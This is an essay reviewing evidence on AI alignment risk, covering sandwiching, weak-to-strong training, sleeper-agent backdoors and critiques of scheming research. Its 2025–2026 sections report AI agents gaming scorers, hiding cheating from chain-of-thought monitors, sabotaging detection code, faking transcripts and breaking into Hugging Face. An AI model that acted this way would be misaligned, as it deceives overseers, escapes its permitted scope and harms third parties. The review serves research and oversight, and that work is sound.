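The evidence for specification gaming was strong, and some of it came from systems in use. One healthcare system, deployed in 2019, used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had worse access to care, so less was spent on them, and the system rated them as healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

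But Hadshar found no example of gaming that had been catastrophic, and explained that one would require an unusual fault, subtle enough that people still put the system in charge of something important, but serious enough to lead it very far from what they wanted. Most faults probably don't meet both conditions. Operators won't install a robot in a power station if it covers its own camera on the first day, and a fault too small to notice will often do little damage.

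Hadshar cited the results of Pan and colleagues as a tentative sign that gaming worsens with capability, and noted that sudden changes might make it hard to anticipate. In a 2022 experiment, larger language models and those with more training on human feedback were more likely to agree with users whatever the facts, and to say they wanted power or wished to avoid being shut down. Hadshar was cautious about these results, because a model may talk about wanting power only because people wrote such things in its training text.

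Hadshar's review found the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weaker. Every example came from a demonstration, and some of the differences between training and testing were crude. In one maze, for example, the cheese was always in the same corner during training but not during testing. Researchers could see only what a system did, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned a wrong goal or a bad habit. A wrong goal may also make a system useless. One program for spotting skin cancer learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of a malignant tumour. It would fail on more varied pictures, so people would be unlikely to keep using it.

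The evidence on power-seeking was the most lopsided, with strong theoretical arguments and formal proofs that many goals give a system reasons to seek power, but no convincing example outside toy environments. If Krakovna was right that existing systems didn't pursue goals consistently enough to show power-seeking, the lack of examples is only weak evidence that later systems will be safe, though it isn't evidence of danger either. Someone who doubts the theory can fairly ask what observation would count against the theory.

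Hadshar interviewed six AI researchers who all worked on existential risk, and no sceptics. This probably made the review more sympathetic to the case for risk than interviews with a wider group would have. Even so, most of them considered the evidence for misaligned power-seeking at least somewhat speculative. Hadshar concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none. This was hard to settle partly because researchers had no good definition of goal-directedness, so they could not reliably tell whether a system was pursuing a goal or following rules of thumb that had worked in training.

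## 2021 to 2025: experiments built to stand in for stronger systems

Researchers cannot yet safely run the most important experiment, in which people try to control a machine that is better than they are at nearly everything. From 2021 they built substitutes for it. They had non-experts supervise a model that knew more than they did, used a weak model to train a strong one, or deliberately put a dangerous fault into a model and then tried to remove it. Theorists before 2015 could only imagine such situations, while experiments can produce results that researchers didn't expect. But each substitute relies on an assumption about future systems. Some critics think this research makes present systems look too dangerous, and others think it will make later ones look too safe.

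### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy suggested that researchers practise aligning models that could already outdo most people at a particular task. One of her examples was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on more medical research than any one doctor had read, along with a lot of outdated and mistaken advice. Researchers could test whether a group of people with no medical training, without consulting a doctor or a textbook, could get it to give only good advice.

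Doctors would mark the result. Cotra called this "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superintelligence, because they lack some of the information the model can draw on and have no sure way to check its answers. The experts take no part until the non-experts are satisfied. If the experts then find mistakes, the researchers change the method and start again.

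Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people a 52-billion-parameter chatbot and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from exams ranging from school to professional level. The other was about stories of about 5,000 words. The chatbot had the whole text, but participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read a story.

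| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the chatbot's help, people closed between half and two-thirds of the gap between their own scores and the experts'. They also scored higher than the chatbot alone, because they checked its answers. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some tested it for contradictions by asking whether each of the four answers was true or false, clearing the conversation each time. For the story questions, they asked for a quotation they could look up.

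The test was small, and its conditions were fairly favourable. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks, then excluded one from each group because those two scored 84 and 89 per cent without help, too high to count as non-experts. The study used answer keys instead of experts. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked, an advantage nobody supervising a superintelligence would have.

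The most worrying result is that when the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached 99 per cent confidence, the highest level, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. Some people had believed plausible falsehoods from the chatbot because they didn't know enough to doubt them. Bowman and colleagues describe the aim of sandwiching as a method that people can use correctly "on the first attempt", with no experts to mark the result. For that purpose, being wrong on nearly one in five answers that seemed almost certain is worse than getting a middling score and knowing it.

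We can learn about superintelligence from this only if questioning a model that makes honest mistakes is good practice for questioning one that misleads people. In a comment under *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one reader predicted that the most likely failure was a result "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". Bowman and colleagues proposed, but had not yet tried, a harder test called debate, in which a model argues both for and against an answer and a person judges. Even a well-behaved model would then have to make its best case for something false.

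Sandwiching also needs somebody who can mark the answers. Doctors can mark medical advice because they mostly agree about what good advice is. If the experts were out of their depth or disagreed, nobody could tell whether the method had worked. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the tasks that most need this kind of supervision are, by definition, those that people struggle to evaluate.

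### Weak models teaching strong ones

Human supervisors are slow and expensive. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced them with a small model. The team, at OpenAI, followed three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers and record its score.
2. Train a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

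They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the large model had recovered:

(score with the weak teacher − weak teacher's own score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak teacher's own score).

Suppose the small model scores 60. The large model scores 72 after learning from the small model's answers, and 80 after learning from correct answers. The share recovered is (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.6. A share of 0 means the large model is no better than its teacher, and a share of 1 means it scores as well as it does after learning from correct answers.

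A large model can outperform the small model that teaches it because it has already learned a great deal from its original training text, and the teacher only has to draw this out. Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable but takes every sarcastic review literally. A large model that can recognise sarcasm might learn from these labels to sort reviews by what the critic thought, and so outperform its teacher. Or it might learn to predict its teacher's labels, and get sarcasm wrong in the same way.

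Burns and colleagues tried this with models spanning a ten-million-fold range of computing power.

| Task | Share recovered with simple training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest models | Reinforcing the large model's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of models of increasing size, each teaching the next |
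| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences |

On the language tasks, reinforcing confidence raised the typical share from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent when the smallest model taught the largest. It was slightly harmful when the student was small, and no remedy worked in every case.

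The last row, which describes a reward model, matters most for alignment. It had the worst results, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train a chatbot against it. Gao and colleagues had found that during that kind of training, scores could keep rising while answers got worse.

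In chess, larger students with the same teacher recovered a smaller share of the gap, though on language tasks they recovered a larger share. If the chess results are the better guide, the method will work less well as machines get further ahead of people.

The large model can also imitate its small teacher too closely. With unlimited examples, it would copy the small model perfectly, and the recovered share would be zero. On the preference task, when the gap between the models was wide, the large model's accuracy against the correct answers often rose at first and then fell during training. Stopping at the peak would have added about 5 percentage points to the recovered share, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the weak teacher has to be fairly good and that the strong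 student mustn't train on its answers for too long.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues explained why it might not last. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. The large models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models.

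The experiment may also have been too easy because people have written about most of these language tasks online, so the large models had probably been trained on examples of capable humans doing them. No such text exists for abilities that humans lack. To check whether this explained the result, the team had AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, teach a model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student still did much better than its teacher, but people can also label pictures and check the labels.

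This assumes that a future system will already have learned what people want, in a form that imperfect teaching can bring out, and that imitating its teachers' mistakes won't be easier. No one could calculate the recovered share for a superhuman task, because the third step requires correct answers.

### Model organisms

In AI safety, a "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a suspected failure, much as biologists use mice and fruit flies to study diseases they can't easily study in people. Evan Hubinger and his colleagues described the best-known case in "Sleeper Agents" (2024). They trained language models to behave well most of the time and to misbehave when a particular cue appeared, for instance by writing code with hidden security flaws. The hidden behaviour persisted after they put the models through standard safety training.

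This resembles the treacherous turn that Bostrom had described, except that the researchers knew the cue and could test for the behavior. Someone who tested the models without the cue would have seen nothing wrong.

The chance that a company releases a deceptive model is the chance that one develops multiplied by the chance that it gets through safety training and testing. With a 90 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of release would be 45 per cent if deception developed in half of all models, but only 0.09 per cent if it developed in one in a thousand. "Sleeper Agents" gives a reason to worry that deceptive models would get through, but it was never meant to estimate how often they develop, because the researchers put the deception there themselves.

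We also have to assume that a fault which develops by accident would respond to treatment much as an installed one does. An accidental fault might be more deeply entangled with the model's other abilities, or less robust. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues, who found that what researchers learn about the inner workings of models with installed faults depends strongly and unpredictably on how the models were trained. If two models with the same fault lead to different conclusions, at least one of them is a poor guide to the accidental version. *How to train your model organism* recommends judging such models by several criteria, including how natural their internal activity looks. This should weed out the most artificial ones, but it can't replace a comparison with a model that nobody meant to make deceptive.

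### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Many researchers also looked for signs that ordinary models, with no faults installed, might already be "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies these risks, so they were not hostile to the subject.

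The ape research had begun well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". People took this as an invented name, though she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. Another psychologist, Herb Terrace, hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for apes in the wild. Then he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and one of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs begging over and over for an orange. Funding for the field disappeared after Terrace published his results.

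Summerfield and colleagues found similar habits in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tricked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeated the story seldom mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing.

Some experiments also lacked proper comparisons. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers took this as a warning that models might hide their abilities during tests, but it could just show that models follow instructions. In a different study, the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games, which is hard to explain innocently. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as cheating, and those might just have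 been poor play.

Summerfield and colleagues also thought that a sinister story could make ordinary confusion look like scheming. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then says another is better, it may waver between them without alarming anyone. Telling a model to finish some maths problems at all costs and then to shut down creates much the same conflict, but researchers may report that the model resists being switched off.

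Their last complaint was that it is misleading to write that a model "pretends" or "understands that it is scheming" when the same model can play many different parts. Similarly, we can't learn how an actor behaves at home from a convincing performance as a gangster.

A researcher who had helped write four of the criticised papers published a mostly friendly reply. The researcher agreed that claims about how often a model would misbehave need careful controls, because almost any model will do almost anything if told to. But some experiments test a company's claim that its model always follows certain rules, and one clear violation is enough to refute that claim, however contrived the scenario. The researcher rejected the complaint about language and argued that if a model is playing a part, users deal with that part, so it makes sense to describe what the character wants.

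I find the reply's distinction between purposes the most useful thing in this exchange.

The criticism that models are only playing a role, like actors, most weakens claims about what they would do unprompted. It does little to weaken "Sleeper Agents", whose researchers openly trained the deception into the model, or sandwiching and weak-to-strong training, which have comparisons built in. The actor analogy is also limited, because a model playing a ruthless assistant with access to a real email account will send real emails.

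Summerfield and colleagues conceded that their comparison fails in one respect, since chimpanzees don't become much more capable every few months. They refused to accept weaker evidence just because the stakes were high. That seems right as a rule for judging evidence, though people can still take precautions against an unproven danger.

Later critics extended the argument. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on human-like misalignment, cites a finding that even similar tests for deception gave inconsistent results. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that the experiments are unrealistic and seldom test a hypothesis, but still considers their results a cause for concern. It recommends tracking real incidents, which did occur in 2026.

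### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection. They doubt that success with present systems will help much with the ones that could kill everyone, which is a direct attack on the third premise, that remedies carry over. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, set out the argument in a long list of reasons for expecting disaster. Soares added a post of his own that year, and they developed the case together in their book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" (2025). In outline, it goes like this:

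1. If a system is too weak to overpower people, they can survive its failures and correct them.
2. If a misaligned system is strong enough to overpower everyone, nobody will be left to correct it.
3. Developers therefore have to work out their methods on weak systems, and the methods must succeed the first time on a dangerous one.
4. The dangerous system will differ from the weak ones in ways that are likely to break those methods.

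Any problem is much harder if the first attempt has to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of working, having ten attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 30 to 97 per cent.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn many things from weaker systems, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth step. He gives several reasons for that step. Some failures can't occur early, because a system has no real opportunity to seize control until it is strong enough. Safeguards may also fail together if capability rises quickly. And experience of the world corrects a machine's false beliefs but not its goals, much as Steinhardt had argued in 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

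He also anticipated model organisms. Researchers could try to bring on later problems early, he wrote, but this would help only if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, reproduced them in the right form and found solutions that still worked on the real problems. A year and a half later, "Sleeper Agents" reproduced one problem that people had foreseen.

The book compares the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Some probes work the first time because their designers understand the physics of space and can recreate much of it in a test chamber. But Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody understands neural networks nearly that well.

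### Christiano and DeepMind reply

Christiano (2022) answered Yudkowsky's list two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He begins with points of agreement, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that there may be no clear warning that everyone accepts.

Christiano's main objection was that Yudkowsky treated two claims as one. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters, but not that they can learn little from earlier attempts. He argued that researchers can run experiments, see methods fail and improve them, as in any other science, and so raise the 30 per cent before they have to rely on it. He also expected AI systems to speed up alignment research before any of them could overpower humanity.

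Some people hope to use each generation of aligned models to supervise the next, so that no single step is very large. If a method has a 99 per cent chance of working at each of ten steps, it has about a 90 per cent chance of working at all of them, but at 90 per cent a step the overall chance is only about 35 per cent. These estimates are too low if people can notice and repair an early failure, as Christiano argues, and too high if early failures stay hidden and are passed on. Burns and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale by training a series of models of increasing size. This helped with chess, made little difference to the language tasks and did not improve predictions of people's preferences.

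Members of DeepMind's alignment team also went through Yudkowsky's list and recorded how far they agreed with each item. According to Krakovna, they disagreed most with his claim that somebody would have to perform a "pivotal act", using a powerful aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Whether he is right affects how large a jump in capability the lessons from weaker systems must hold across. Yudkowsky thinks a careful company can't just stay with systems it knows how to control, because a careless one will soon build something stronger. If companies could agree to hold back, they could take smaller steps and spend longer on each. Krakovna was more hopeful about such an agreement, at least among Western companies.

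She did agree with him that dangerous creativity is hard to separate from the useful kind. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo won a game with the help of a move that no human expert would have considered. A system that could find a similarly unexpected solution to cancer could also find an unexpected way to stop people from interfering with it.

Krakovna and her colleagues found Soares's version of the argument vague, so they divided it into three claims: capabilities jump suddenly, existing alignment methods then stop working, and people can't step in quickly enough. The disaster he described requires all three to be true. Even if the first two were, for example, people might notice warning signs and stop training. The team also wanted to know what would cause such a jump inside a neural network, which a comparison with human evolution doesn't explain.

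### "More Is Different for AI"

Steinhardt had taken a position between these two in January 2022, in a series of posts called "More Is Different for AI", a title borrowed from the physicist Philip Anderson. Uranium produces a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed together, and Steinhardt similarly expected AI systems to change qualitatively as they grew. This puts him close to Yudkowsky on the fourth step. His own experiments with Pan and Bhatia had found sudden changes of this kind.

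But he thought findings from experiments on smaller systems often carried over surprisingly far. He also wanted researchers to use thought experiments to anticipate failures that no existing system could show.

The history of uranium partly supports him. Before Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reaction in 1942, they built a series of smaller piles that couldn't sustain one. They used measurements of these piles to estimate how large a self-sustaining one would have to be. So it is possible to learn about a sudden change safely, before it happens. But Fermi had a theory of how neutrons multiply, so he could calculate where the change would come. Researchers who study neural networks rely on curves fitted to past results, which may not hold for much stronger systems.

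### What would count as evidence

The strongest support for Christiano's side would come if researchers developed a remedy on one generation of models, published how well they expected it to work on the next few, and turned out to be right, including when a new ability appeared abruptly. It would also help if serious failures kept appearing first in mild forms, and if fixing the mild form prevented the serious one. Denison and colleagues found that fixing the mild form was only partly successful in preventing the serious one.

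Evidence for Yudkowsky's side would include a fix that passed every test on several generations of AI systems and then abruptly failed on a stronger one, a serious failure that occurred without a milder version appearing first, or a fault that returned in a new form each time someone removed it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such results could change an observer's mind. The observer starts out thinking Christiano and Yudkowsky are equally likely to be right, and gives a remedy a 90 per cent chance of surviving each new generation if Christiano is right and 70 per cent if Yudkowsky is. Five successes in a row would make the observer about 78 per cent confident in Christiano. A failure in the first generation would make them 75 per cent confident in Yudkowsky.

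These figures assume that the two views lead to different predictions about systems that aren't yet dangerous. Yudkowsky could say that he expects remedies to keep working until a system is strong enough to overpower people. Both views would then imply the same odds for every safe test, so no number of successes would favour either. His opponents can fairly ask him for an earlier prediction, such as which remedies will fail and at roughly what level of ability, and he can ask them which failure, short of a catastrophe, would persuade them to stop.

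## 2025 to 2026: specification gaming in the strongest systems

Until 2025, most evidence of specification gaming came from small agents or from models that researchers had set up to fail. Then the strongest commercial models began gaming ordinary tests. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents trying to pass such a test broke into another company's computers.

### o3 and the clock

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sets models programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. It tested OpenAI's o3 for three weeks before the model's release in April 2025 and found that o3 gamed the score in about 1 to 2 per cent of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. In one task that rewarded fast programs, o3 replaced the computer's timing functions with its own code, which returned very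 short times, so it scored well while doing little of the calculation.

How often a model cheats depends partly on the tests used, which an average doesn't show. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described similar cheating by models from several developers. One of them, o3, cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts at a set of software tasks (0.7 per cent), but in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks (30 per cent), where it could more easily see how the scoring worked.

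The models could tell that users didn't want them to cheat. METR found that the models disavowed such tricks when asked about them, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that telling the models not to cheat made almost no difference. On this evidence, Garfinkel was right to expect that very capable machines would understand what their operators meant, but that understanding didn't stop the cheating, which METR suspected reinforcement learning had encouraged. What a model says about cheating and what it does during a task are separate outputs, and training can improve one without improving the other.

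### Penalising the stated intention to cheat

Models such as o3 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI reported using this text to detect and discourage cheating. They had trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to pass the tests without writing a working program, for example by making the program quit early in a way that counted as a pass. The model often stated its plan in the chain of thought. A weaker model caught 95 per cent of these cheats when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

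The researchers then reduced the reward whenever the weaker model detected an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the reasoning model stopped stating the intention but kept cheating.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five and cheating succeeds nine times in ten. A success earns 1 point, and getting caught loses 1 point.

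| Strategy | Chance of getting caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0% | 0.20 |
| Cheat and state the plan | 95% | −0.05 |
| Cheat without stating it | 10% | 0.80 |

The penalty makes honest work better than open cheating, but silent cheating is better still. With these numbers, honest work would be the best option only if the monitor caught more than 70 per cent of silent cheats. The written intention was a proxy for cheating, and the model learned to cheat without writing down its intention.

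Baker and his colleagues advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, because they would lose their best way to notice misbehaviour. A developer who judged the remedy by how often the model wrote about cheating would have wrongly thought it had worked. This is a problem for the third premise, that remedies tested on present failures will help prevent later ones.

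### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported what else a model may learn when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks they knew were open to cheating, taken from the company's real training. During training, they ran six tests for other kinds of misbehaviour.

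Scores on all six tests began to rise around the time the model was cheating successfully in more than 2 per cent of its attempts. Nobody had trained it to misbehave in these other ways. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

It is fairly clear that learning to cheat caused the rise in misbehaviour, because a second model trained on the same tasks, but with reward taken away for cheating, did not score higher on the six tests. The documents don't explain the difference either, since they had not increased misbehaviour before the cheating began. Unlike the 2024 experiment on reward tampering, this one did not lead the model through a series of increasingly serious offences. It provides some of the best support for the first premise, that present failures share a cause with the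 feared ones, although the researchers did have to teach the model the tricks.

The researchers also tested remedies. Ordinary safety training with human ratings made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Another remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers think cheating teaches a model to break rules in general only when it goes against the model's instructions.

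This remedy stops the misbehaviour from spreading but doesn't stop the cheating, so the company still ends up with bad programs. Penalising the cheating prevented both, but only because the researchers could detect it. Baker's experiment shows how a penalty can make cheating harder to detect.

Other experiments give different results on how readily cheating spreads. The forum post *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned to game tasks where the harm was minor. Their rate of successful gaming on tasks with serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 per cent. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. This slightly supports the second premise, that the cause persists or gets worse with capability, but the evidence comes from only two models and from invented tasks that resembled one another.

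Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Their *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to cheat was harder than expected. Models from the Qwen 3 family were very slow to learn to cheat unless the researchers asked them to look for loopholes. In another family, GPT-OSS, cheating spread from problem to problem much more readily. How readily a model learns to cheat seems to depend on how developers train it as well as how capable it is.

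### Eleven hours or 270

By 2026 gaming was common enough to make measurements of capability unreliable. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

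For example, suppose that 100 attempts at a 50-hour task include 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cheats. The success rate is 40 per cent if cheats count as failures, 57 per cent if METR leaves them out, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The time horizon is therefore below 50 hours if cheats count as failures, and above 50 hours otherwise.

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheats as failures may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Companies use capability tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so an error could leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

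Specification gaming occurred in more than one model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) reported that at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. It also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

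### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to get in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone, without the internet.

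Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck found a way to leave each other messages, then got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later also gained full control of a group of computers inside OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging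 Face ended, and disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could do their tasks had much less reason to look for help.

The behaviour had begun in ordinary training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It kept trying and attacked one of the few tools it had. Four days later another agent left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training had reinforced it, just as training had taught the office robot to cover its camera.

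### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got the flag, and on an impossible task no agent could get it in the intended way. Ajeya Cotra, who had proposed sandwiching in 2021 and was now one of METR's investigators, at first thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, though they did not need to steal them.

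Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get round, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

The agents also tried to hide what they had done. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes that METR found were small tests. In the cases the investigators read, the agents always reasoned about deceiving the automatic scorer, never people.

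We know about these motives from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so they are probably more reliable than they would be after penalties like those Baker tested. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Summerfield and colleagues criticized earlier stories of scheming partly because a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4. That complaint does not apply to this incident, because nobody suggested Hugging Face to the agents.

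METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, who spent six days in its offices. They couldn't run the main model themselves. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of that comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people understand it.

The team also had far too much to read, and gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the team as saying they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident that they would have. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasoning.

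### From proxy problem to direct harm

In its account of the incident, OpenAI gave the 2016 boat race as an older example of the same behaviour. The boat-race agent could only steer, whereas the agents in July could write programs, search the internet and divide up the work.

The boat race mattered only because it might teach people about stronger systems. After July 2026, specification gaming was also harmful in itself, so even a company that did not care about superintelligence had reason to prevent it.

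Hugging Face was one outside target, and *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) describes another. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people and used them to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

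Ordinary users report smaller harms. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, on the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 217 of the complaints as reward hacking and rated 121 of the full 3,607 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and, as with Krakovna's list, we don't know how many tasks went well.

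The Hugging Face attack also weakens one of Hadshar's reasons for doubting that gaming would become catastrophic. She argued that a fault could lead to catastrophe only if it was subtle enough for people to put the system in charge of something important. But these agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers during a test, without anyone putting them in charge of the servers, so the fault didn't have to go unnoticed until the model's release.

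The July incident is mainly evidence that more capable agents can do more damage in pursuit of a score. It can't show whether stronger models game their tasks more often, and later comparisons suggest that some do so less often.

### Less cheating or better concealment?

Developers had already reported large improvements in related behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* described training o3 to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. OpenAI warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the model might have improved partly because it had learned to recognise tests more often.

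In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan compared models from several developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and the news site Fakti give these rates of reward hacking across 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
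| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so it seems that developers can greatly reduce gaming, at least in tests like these. The table also contradicts a simple version of the second premise, that capability alone makes gaming more frequent. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were among the most capable models available, but they had some of the lowest rates.

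The comparison used only twenty-five scenarios, and o3's results in 2025 showed how much a rate can change with the choice of tasks. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls its findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first. It would therefore help if someone without such ties repeated the comparison.

The harder question is what a low rate means. If the scoring never accuses an honest model, then

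measured rate = true rate of gaming × share of gaming that the test detects.

A measured rate of 0.8 per cent could mean that a model games 0.8 per cent of tasks and always gets caught, or that it games 8 per cent and gets caught one time in ten. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The measurement would then be accurate for the test but would not apply to ordinary use.

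OpenAI's own findings about GPT-6.2 Astra are a reason to take both possibilities seriously. According to the model's safety report, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. These findings don't show that it cheated undetected in Gray Swan's scenarios. A model that can evade a monitor may not do so, and a scorer that checks only the model's actions doesn't depend on what it writes in its reasoning.

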